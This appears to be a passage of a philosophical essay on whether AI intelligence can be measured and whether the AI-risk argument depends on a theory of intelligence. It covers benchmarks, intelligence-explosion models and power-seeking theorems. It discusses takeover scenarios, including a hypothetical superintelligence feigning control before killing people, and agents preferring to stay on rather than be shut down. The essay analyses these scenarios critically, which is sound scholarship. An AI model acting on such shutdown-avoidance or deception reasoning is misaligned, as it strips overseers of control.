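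Astra was also efficient by ARC Prize's measure. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who finished it. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish humans from AI.

However, counting moves measures only the experience a player gets during the game. Astra's developers had already trained it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and there is no agreed way to compare that with a person's childhood or the evolution of the human brain. People could therefore call Astra a better learner than most humans or a very inefficient one, depending on whether they count all its earlier training.

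ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not claim that Astra has reached this standard. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. A test like this can show that a system falls short of general intelligence, but passing it never rules out failure at an untested skill.

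### Borrowing the human blueprint

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of an educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and long-term memory, and gives each a weight of 10%, so a score of 100% means AGI. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory in psychology, a version of the hierarchy with g at the top and narrower abilities below it. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60%.

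The total combines very uneven scores. GPT-5 did well on tests of knowledge but had almost no ability to store new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every area, so strength in one should not fully make up for a severe weakness in another. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on memory storage has an ordinary average of 90% but a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) of zero. A person with profound amnesia might have a similar profile, and 90% would be a poor guide to how well that person could cope alone. Which average is more appropriate depends on how far a system can work around its weaknesses. A machine that cannot form memories, for example, may be able to keep written notes.

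*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the 2025 definition with specifying whom it compares machines to and drawing on a century of test construction. It also points out that the definition doesn't make clear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. The definition also leaves out autonomous agency, which matters a great deal for the argument about existential risk because a system could score 100% without pursuing any goals of its own.

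The list of abilities is also weak as a general theory because psychologists arrived at it by studying how people differ, and tests of differences reveal little about abilities that nearly everyone shares. A machine might lack something so basic to human life that no IQ test includes it, or have abilities that humans lack. And since the scale stops at 100%, it can't measure how far a superintelligence would exceed an educated adult.

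### A general factor in benchmark scores

Researchers have also looked for general intelligence in machines the way Spearman looked for it in schoolchildren, treating language models as the pupils and benchmarks as the school subjects. The general factor, g, explains more of the variation in the models' scores than it does in any human data, where it typically explains about 40%.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer reports 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks. An earlier study of 29 models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), divided performance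 into comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but the three were correlated.

Such figures could arise without any general capacity inside the models. Cars became faster, safer and more comfortable over the twentieth century, so if someone ranked a hundred years of cars on all three qualities, the rankings would agree closely. Factor analysis would find a "general car factor" that mostly reflected the year of manufacture. Language models have likewise improved on nearly everything at once.

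Krakauer tested this by removing the average improvement over time from each benchmark and analysing the rest. The general factor still explained 77% of the variation, so progress over time accounts for only part of the factor. When he compared models from different periods on four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among those released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. That last group contained only four models, and Krakauer treats the apparent decline as provisional. Still, it makes sense that the factor would weaken as companies start to improve different abilities by different methods.

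Model size is another possible cause. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the comprehension factor in the study of 29 models correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model. That is enough to account for about half the variation in comprehension. Ilić and Gignac also found that bigger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns.

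Models also learn from overlapping internet text, and developers tune them to do well on well-known benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* points out that many of those benchmarks may measure nearly the same thing. Ilić and Gignac themselves prefer the term "achievement" to "intelligence", because the tests mostly measure what models have learned and give little evidence of how well they would handle something new.

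The evidence therefore neither establishes nor excludes a single capacity. AI researchers could investigate this more directly than psychologists can, by training many models of the same size on deliberately different material and seeing whether the factor still appeared. If the factor comes from shared training, a high score is weak evidence about tasks unlike those in the training data.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assumes a single dimension of ability in order to compare models that have taken different tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, such that:

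expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50% on it. The slope (a) reflects how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a × (C − D) is 2, the model should score 88%. Epoch's software searches for the values of a, C and D that best reproduce all the scores Epoch has collected. Examiners use similar methods to compare pupils who sat different exams, provided that enough other pupils sat more than one of them.

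Epoch sets the scale of its index by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, just as Celsius assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water. Water at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as water at 10, and a score of 150 doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more intelligent than a model at 130. The index is still good for tracking which models are ahead and how fast the leading models are improving.

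### Is a theory of deep learning on the way?

A deeper theory might come from studying how machines learn. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and training adjusts their parameters in many small steps to reduce their errors. Researchers can record every parameter at every step, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of this process is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with physics. They admit that no unified framework yet explains why networks work so well, and that developers still find their training methods largely by trial and error.

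The theory has already produced some practical results. One of the most important settings in training is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network. With the usual methods, the best learning rate changes as networks become wider, so engineers can't simply tune a small network and reuse its setting in a large one. Theorists worked out how to rescale the network so that the best rate stays nearly constant, and engineers can now find it with less computation by tuning a small model.

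*Scaling laws* are the best-known regularity. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts on average. As developers increase the computing power, the data or the size of the model, the loss falls along a smooth curve. For computing power C, the simplest form of the law is:

loss = A × C^(−b)

A and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by 11%, and another tenfold increase reduces what remains by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. Laws like this help companies plan expensive training runs, but they describe a pattern without explaining it, much as Kepler described planetary orbits before Newton explained them. Simon and colleagues say they do not know why the loss follows a power law or what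 determines the exponent b. No one can reliably calculate b in advance for realistic systems.

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, we could not predict which abilities a model will have, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one word in 10,000 in the test text is a single-digit answer to a sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of about 2.3 on each of these answers, in the usual units, while a model that has learned arithmetic has a loss close to zero. Learning arithmetic lowers the average loss by only about 0.00023, which would be almost invisible on a scaling curve. Two models with the same loss could also be good at different things. Forecasters who extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete rely on an observed trend that does not follow from the scaling laws.

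Simon and colleagues hope to see major progress on the exponents within a decade. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a trained network's inner workings to biology, and the study of its capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place psychology farthest from learning mechanics, so even a successful theory of how networks learn might not let people predict what a very capable network would try to do.

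## Does the argument for AI risk depend on a theory of intelligence?

Premise 1 of the risk argument is about machines far more intelligent than humans. Premise 2 relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The argument works only if "intelligence" means the same thing in premise 1 and in the orthogonality thesis.

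### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the case for AI risk makes this kind of mistake. They reduce it to two premises: the *singularity claim* (that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control) and the orthogonality thesis. Proponents conclude from these that superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

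According to Müller and Cannon, the singularity claim is about *general intelligence*, meaning the full range of human cognitive abilities at or above the human level, while the orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, meaning skill at achieving whatever goals one has. If they are right, the argument for AI risk is invalid because its premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

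A defender could use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, but Müller and Cannon think that this would make at least one premise false. If it means general intelligence, then Bostrom's superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain of interest, including ethics. Such a machine would presumably see that it is wrong to kill everyone to make paperclips, so it could not have just any goal, as the orthogonality thesis requires. If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis seems to hold, but a machine that only finds means to a fixed end might not be able to escape human control.

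Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI risk readily imagine this machine working out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that thinks so far beyond the game would not also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. They write that the line between the two kinds of thinking "seems to be arbitrary."

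### Would a superintelligence change its mind?

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon had listed four possible explanations for why a machine might keep a terrible goal: it cannot reflect on its goals, it can but never does, it reflects on them but never revises them, or it revises them but does not act on the revision. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that humans can, and the last because AI researchers use the word "goal" for whatever a system's actions aim at. He grants that the machine might sometimes reflect on its final goal, so his case rests on the claim that reflection would rarely change it.

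Suppose a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips would result from each. Switching to ecosystems would almost certainly lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its goal.

Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the machine and can read its goal from its code. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine starts to care about ecosystems, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine then changes its goal because doing so produces more paperclips.

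Häggström answers the Go example by distinguishing the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether killing all humans is bad. But greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer victories at Go", killing everyone is not bad when it does not change the number of victories. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can see that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

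This reply fails if what Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, meaning that moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to obey. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they all hold but concedes that his reasoning is partly circular, because he assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal, which the Tall Order denies. Even if the Tall Order were true, humans might not be safe. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace humans with some arrangement of matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

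Häggström has the stronger argument about equivocation. Understanding ethics is useful to an agent with bad goals. A con artist has to understand trust and honesty very well to exploit them, and understanding them better does not make the con artist honest. A machine could therefore have general intelligence, including an excellent grasp of ethics, and use all of it only as a means to its goals.

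But his paperclip machine is a special case, because it has one fixed goal and judges every proposal by it. People often can't say what their final goals are, and they sometimes change their minds about what matters. Häggström attributes this to human confusion, but systems that learn from human writing might be similarly confused. Reflection could then change their goals, though not necessarily for the better. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that goals might settle at a limited number of end points, fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows but more than the one that objective morality would imply.

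The orthogonality thesis therefore still holds as a claim about what is possible, which is all Bostrom meant by it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that some writers move from this to a claim about what is likely, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the thesis can show. The singularity claim is also still meaningful if it refers to systems far better than humans at achieving goals in the real world. But no definition can establish that people will build such systems or lose control of them.

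### An intelligence explosion without a definition

Good's intelligence explosion is one reason to expect such systems. A process in which intelligent machines make more intelligent machines seems to require a definition of intelligence, but the philosopher David Chalmers tried to do without one in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His argument applies to any capacity, here called G, that meets two conditions:

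- An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to make systems with G.
- G goes along, at least loosely, with other abilities that people care about.

If people can make a system with somewhat more G than they have, then by the first condition that system can make one with still more, and so on. The second condition is that something important grows along with G. Otherwise, machines might only get better at making machines that are good at nothing else, which would not matter much. The argument doesn't require deciding whether G is intelligence.

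The word "proportionate" brings back part of the difficulty, because a 10% increase makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, which neither IQ nor Epoch's index has. But someone could choose a capacity that has one, such as training efficiency, measured by how much computing power a developer needs to produce a model of a given standard. If a new method needs half as much, efficiency has doubled. Whether training efficiency meets Chalmers's two conditions is an empirical question.

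Chalmers found proportionate gains plausible because small differences in human ability seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while most people of his time designed nothing comparable. But Turing worked at the beginning of a new field, and one great advance does not show that a long series of them will follow.

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the assumption of sustained growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, a result that The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) also cites. Density kept rising because the industry kept adding researchers. A defender of an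 intelligence explosion can reply that AI would supply millions more. But they would face the same increase in difficulty, so the outcome would depend on whether the number of researchers or the difficulty grew faster.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. Suppose 80% of the time spent developing a new AI system goes to thinking and programming, and the other 20% to running experiments. If machines cut the thinking and programming time to zero, development would be five times as fast. Further improvements in their thinking would not make it any faster unless the experiments also became faster.

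The Korea Times uses the Manhattan Project as a historical example. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, the Los Alamos laboratory, with its famous physicists, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been made without scientists, or by scientists alone. The comparison has limits, since shares of cost don't measure how long each part took, and a clever enough physicist might have found a cheaper way to produce the materials. Still, even much greater geniuses at Los Alamos would have had to wait for plutonium.

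A third point of Thorstad's concerns Chalmers's second condition, the link between G and the abilities people care about. In several fields, including computer chess, computing power has grown exponentially while performance has improved only roughly linearly. If G is computing power, the link looks weak. But chess performance is linear on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead to 100 to 1. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The link can look strong or weak depending on the measure, so anyone who claims that an ability will explode should say how they are measuring it.

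### Gains that compound and gains that run out

A numerical example shows why Chalmers's first condition matters. Suppose the first generation of AI systems has 10% more of some capacity than its makers. The table shows three ways the process could continue, with the makers' level set at 1.

| Generation | Gains of 10% every time | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on |
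|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |

If each generation of machines improves on the last by 10%, capacity grows without limit. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total increase never gets much beyond 21%, even if the machines keep improving themselves forever.

In the middle column, each generation's gain is 10% divided by its generation number. These gains also shrink towards zero, but the total has no upper limit. The total takes more than 600 generations to double, so a process can be unlimited in theory and still be far too slow to count as an explosion.

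Speed also depends on how long each generation takes. If capacity grows 10% a generation and each generation takes a year, it doubles in a little over seven years. That growth is sustained, but it would leave people plenty of time to react. Now suppose that each generation also works 10% faster than the last, so that the first takes a year, the second about eleven months, and so on. Infinitely many generations would then fit into eleven years. That is physically impossible, so some limit outside the formula would have to take effect, and we can't tell from the formula whether it would do so just above the human level or far beyond it.

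*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number that could help determine which column AI research resembles. It is named after the reproduction number of an epidemic, which grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. The number for AI compares how strongly better AI speeds up AI research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

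This makes AI progress hard to interpret. AI research could pass the threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. Progress could also be rapid below the threshold, for instance because companies were spending more money, so rapid progress doesn't show that an explosion has begun. To find out, researchers would have to measure the feedback itself, including how well improvements carry over into successor systems.

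Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They describe AI progress as a set of feedback loops and use *elasticities*, which give the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. In a simplified loop with two steps, AI that is 10% better raises research output by 5% (an elasticity of 0.5), and 5% more research output makes the next AI 5% better (an elasticity of 1). The product of the two elasticities is 0.5, so each gain is half the previous one, as in the right-hand column of the table. If the product were 1, the gains would stay at 10%, and if it were above 1, they would grow.

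On their back-of-the-envelope calculation, the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. This is the most direct evidence so far on Chalmers's first condition, but it is weak, because such a rough calculation could easily be wrong by enough to reverse the conclusion.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capability. AI systems might become much better at the benchmarks developers use for AI research without becoming much better at other economically valuable work. Chalmers's second condition would then fail even if his first held.

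According to Anthropic, its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that its engineers merge into the company's software. This is a company's figure about its own product, and it doesn't show whether the feedback is above the threshold for an explosion. That depends on how much sooner the next model arrives and how much better it is, which the share of code doesn't measure. Engineers who no longer type most of their code may still spend their days deciding what to build, checking the results and waiting for experiments to finish.

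The risk argument does not require an intelligence explosion. Premise 1 requires only that people build systems far more capable than humans, which they might do through decades of ordinary research. An explosion would mainly affect how much warning people had. Thorstad's objections therefore weaken the version of the argument that assumes an explosion much more than the version that assumes gradual progress.

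### Pinker, Aaronson and Alexander

Steven Pinker's more basic objection is that "superintelligence" does not describe anything that could exist, because intelligence is not the kind of thing that can simply increase. He first argued about this at length in 2022 with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that he and Scott Alexander were more impressed by the abilities of GPT-3, then a leading language model, while Pinker and some others were more impressed by its blunders.

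In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson then passed on to Pinker a challenge from the writer Sarah Constantin. Pinker had long defended the g factor as a valid measure of differences between people. Constantin asked why, if g measures something real, it couldn't increase well beyond the human maximum, even if not to infinity.

Pinker replied that g is useful for comparing people but irrelevant to AI. He likened it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good suspension and sound systems, but the rating does not explain how an engine works, and nobody could build a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He added that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it had existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could beat people at parts of an IQ test, such as remembering digits, but could not drive a car or cure cancer.

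He also compared superintelligence to the superpowers of comic-book heroes. Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognise Superman on meeting him. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but each works in its own way. No single "superpower" explains them all or could be scaled up to produce more abilities.

Aaronson thought this answer conceded a good deal. If people could recognise a superintelligence, he argued, the concept makes sense, and the remaining question is whether anyone could build one. As an example, he suggested a being that surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal, be light enough to carry and run on little energy, and evolution never selected it for skill at abstract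 mathematics. Aaronson saw no reason to think such a brain was anywhere near the physical limit.

Pinker was right that g ranks people within a population and supplies no scale for other minds. That answers Constantin, but Aaronson's argument from the limits on the brain doesn't rely on g. His argument concerns a being that understands more than any human, and the superhero comparison doesn't show that such a being is impossible. The comparison does show that success at many separate tasks need not come from one underlying power. Aaronson pointed out that a 19th-century sceptic could similarly have asked why one device should play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums, but the computer turned out to do all three with a single mechanism.

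The dispute revived on 20 September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most scenarios of AI doom, including the paperclip maximiser, are "preposterous". According to a summary of the letter by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he complained that such scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become.

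Alexander quotes Pinker's main conceptual argument in his reply. Pinker thinks the doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and ends in omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and is limited by what it knows about the world, which it can learn only through observation and experiment.

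Alexander answers that he doesn't need a philosophical theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no good argument that it will do so at today's level or just below human level. He therefore concludes that AI will exceed human intelligence at some point.

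As further support, he cites general factors in animals and in AI systems, including a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He speculates that a single law might someday relate intelligence to the number of neurons in animals and to the size and training of AI models. He doesn't ask Pinker to accept this, and the general factors aren't enough to establish it, because they show that abilities have risen together but not why.

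Alexander's best reply draws on a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argues that machines can never be larger than humans because size is not a single quantity. Some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, and a snake can be longer than a person without being taller. Yet a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a human. Vague words cause trouble in close cases, and Alexander thinks a superintelligence would not be a close case.

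Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with a scenario that Alexander helped write, in which a superintelligent AI pretends to be under control, makes the world rich and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The conceptual disagreement had changed little. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for "calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir" and asks what Alexander's machine is supposed to be smarter at.

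Pinker's claim about mechanisms is probably true, but it weakens the case for AI risk less than he suggests. Human brains are also mechanisms that are good at some problems and bad at others, and they have to learn about the world by observing it, yet humans came to control the planet. His argument gives reason to doubt that a machine could be omniscient or work out a cure for cancer by thought alone, but the risk argument only requires a machine that does better than humans under the same limits.

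### What a ranking of models shows

With universal intelligence, changing how tasks are weighted can reverse the order of two agents. Alexander's ranking of GPT models avoids this problem because if GPT-6 beats GPT-3 at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Likewise, a cruise ship is bigger than a person because it is longer, wider, taller and heavier.

Nobody can yet rank humans and AI systems in this way, because each is still better at some things. Alexander replies that if AI keeps improving, it will eventually surpass humans even at the tasks it is worst at. Such a machine would be more intelligent than humans on any reasonable weighting of the tasks. The idea of superintelligence therefore makes sense without a theory or a scale, and to that extent Alexander's argument against Pinker succeeds.

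But the ranking doesn't imply that such a machine will ever exist. In the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, ..., every number is greater than the one before, but none reaches 1. Each GPT model could likewise be better than the last without the series ever reaching the human level on some tasks. Alexander is right that nobody has shown where the ceiling is. But he needs further support to argue that it lies above the human level, such as Aaronson's point about the constraints on the brain or the fact that AI has already overtaken people at many tasks.

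A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the ranks are. If a runner finishes fifth, then fourth, then third, her positions don't show whether she is a second or an hour behind the winner. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes this objection to the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schoolchild and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and extended the line to AGI by 2027. Extending the line requires equal steps, and nobody has shown that the step from preschool to elementary school is the same size as the step from there to high school. Forecasters can avoid the problem by measuring something with real units, such as the number of hours a task takes a skilled person, but then they are predicting the length of tasks and have to argue separately that long tasks are the ones that matter.

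A higher rank also doesn't show how much the better mind can accomplish with its advantage. A superintelligence could do no better than draw with a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. At Go, a modest advantage in skill is enough to win nearly every game. The Korea Times argues that AI is strongest in fields such as coding and mathematics, where feedback is quick and clear, and weaker where results come slowly, as in curing cancer. Taking control from humanity would involve many activities, some more like Go and others more like noughts and crosses. A machine that outranked every human at persuasion might talk its way past almost any guard, or it might do only slightly better than the best con artist.

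## What can be predicted or proved about powerful agents without such a theory?

Someone playing a strong chess engine cannot predict its moves. If they could, they would play as well as it does. But they can predict that they will lose. Many people who worry about AI risk think that we can likewise predict the outcome a superintelligence will bring about without predicting the steps it will take, and that we need no theory of intelligence to do so.

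In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that superintelligent machines would beat humanity in a conflict as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. The book includes a story about how the disaster might happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the story comes with the caveat that it is only an example and nobody can know for sure.

Chess players have good reason for their confidence. The Elo rating system predicts a player's average score from d, the number of points by which the opponent's rating exceeds their own:

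expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

With a rating of 2853, Magnus Carlsen would be 696 points behind the engine Stockfish 14, rated at an estimated 3549. The Elo formula gives him an expected score of 0.018, or about two points from a hundred games, where a draw counts as half a point. Such estimates are crude when the gap is so large, but nobody doubts that Stockfish would win the match. The engine doesn't have to be perfect to win. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* mentions puzzles a couple of hundred moves deep that humans can solve and computers cannot.

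These ratings summarise many games with the same rules and the same starting position, in which both players can see every piece. The starting position matters as well as skill. An engine with only its king left could not beat a beginner, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. There is no rating for taking control of the world, because AI and humanity have played no such games. The rules would include whatever physics and biology allow, and the AI would start on computers that people own and can unplug.

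The nearest substitute for ratings would be measured results in the contests a takeover would involve, such as breaking into computers and persuading people. But someone would still have to judge how much of an advantage humans would start with.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to the book, calls its case "more of an extended metaphor than an argument". It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't state their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could refute. The chess metaphor is weakest at explaining why an AI would seek power. Stockfish tries to checkmate its opponent because its programmers built it to. The comparison may support premise 4 of the risk argument, that machines seeking power could succeed, but it gives no reason to believe premise 3, that they would seek it at all. Several researchers have tried to prove something close to premise 3 mathematically.

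### A theorem about keeping options open

The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021). Its model has a finite number of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. An optimal agent always takes the actions that collect the most total reward.

Suppose an agent can either switch off for good or stay on and settle in any of three final states, A, B or C. We don't know what the agent values, so we draw a reward for each of the four final states (off, A, B and C) independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best state is A, B or C in three cases out of four, so in those cases the agent does best by staying on. If staying on left 99 states open, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

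The theorem by Turner and his colleagues doesn't require independent draws. Take an agent that gets 4 for being off, 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and therefore prefers to be off. These numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The agent prefers to be off in the 6 where off gets the 4, and prefers to stay on in the other 18.

The theorem generalises this count. Suppose the futures one action leads to include a relabelled copy of all the futures another action leads to, and the agent cannot reach those futures in any other way. Then at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. In this sense, "most" goals favour keeping options open.

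Turner and his colleagues also define the power of a state s:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

- V(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect starting from s.
- R(s) is the reward for s itself, which they subtract because power concerns the future.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.
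- The average covers all the rewards the agent might have, weighted by how likely they are.

Power here means the ability to get what one wants, whatever that may be. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while an agent that is on and can choose among three states has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

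This theorem is the closest result in the field to Carnot's limit on heat engines, because it applies to optimal agents regardless of what they are made of or how they think. But Carnot's limit holds for every engine, while the theorem covers only a majority of possible goals, so any particular agent may have a goal it doesn't cover.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, because real AI systems are not optimal. The condition concerns decision procedures with an adjustable setting. In one example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the procedure picks outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B if it is any of the other five. This procedure is *retargetable* from A to B because replacing the 1 with any other number changes its choice from A to B. A procedure that picks A at every setting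 is not retargetable, so the paper's theorem doesn't apply to it.

A rule that looks up a number has no intelligence, so the result doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. However, Turner and Tadepalli's "tendency" is a count across settings, so predicting what a real system will do also requires knowing which settings its training is likely to produce.

### What training does to the odds

In the example with four final states, the 75% figure came from treating all four alike, which developers have no reason to do. They might train an agent to value shutting down when told to, or they might reward it only for completing tasks, which it cannot do when it is off. In the table, the rewards for A, B and C are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but training has changed the range for being off.

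| Range of the reward for being off | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 97% |
| 0 to 1 | 75% |
| 0 to 2 | 37.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 0% |

Staying on leaves three states open in every row, yet the chance ranges from 0 to 97%. We would have to study a real system's training to know which row resembles it.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point with a human example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He supposes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways to shuffle his values that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He thinks an AI system with a decent ability to learn values, and decent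 though imperfect training, could be just as unlikely to end up with shuffled values.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose developers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the agent can settle in any of them, the best of the twelve final states will be in Dreamland three times out of four. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers can remove the threat by building a big enough Dreamland. A clever agent might instead see that all the dream states are much the same, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what it would choose.

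A defender could reply that the outside world offers far more outcomes than any Dreamland, and that an agent might care about the differences between those outcomes. That is plausible, but it makes an assumption about the agent's goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need none.

In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner softened an early description of his results because one link he had shown between power and instrumental convergence was "a bit tautological". He and colleagues later proved that an action can lead to more power without being more often optimal, so the connection is not true by definition. By 2024, Turner was writing that AI alignment research was partly founded on confused ideas, and that some of the policies its supporters were promoting in Washington seemed to rest on unsound arguments.

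### How much power would an agent seek?

Even an agent that prefers to stay on may have no wish to rule the world. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

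The risk argument needs the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries. A state that seeks power need not destroy all its rivals, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

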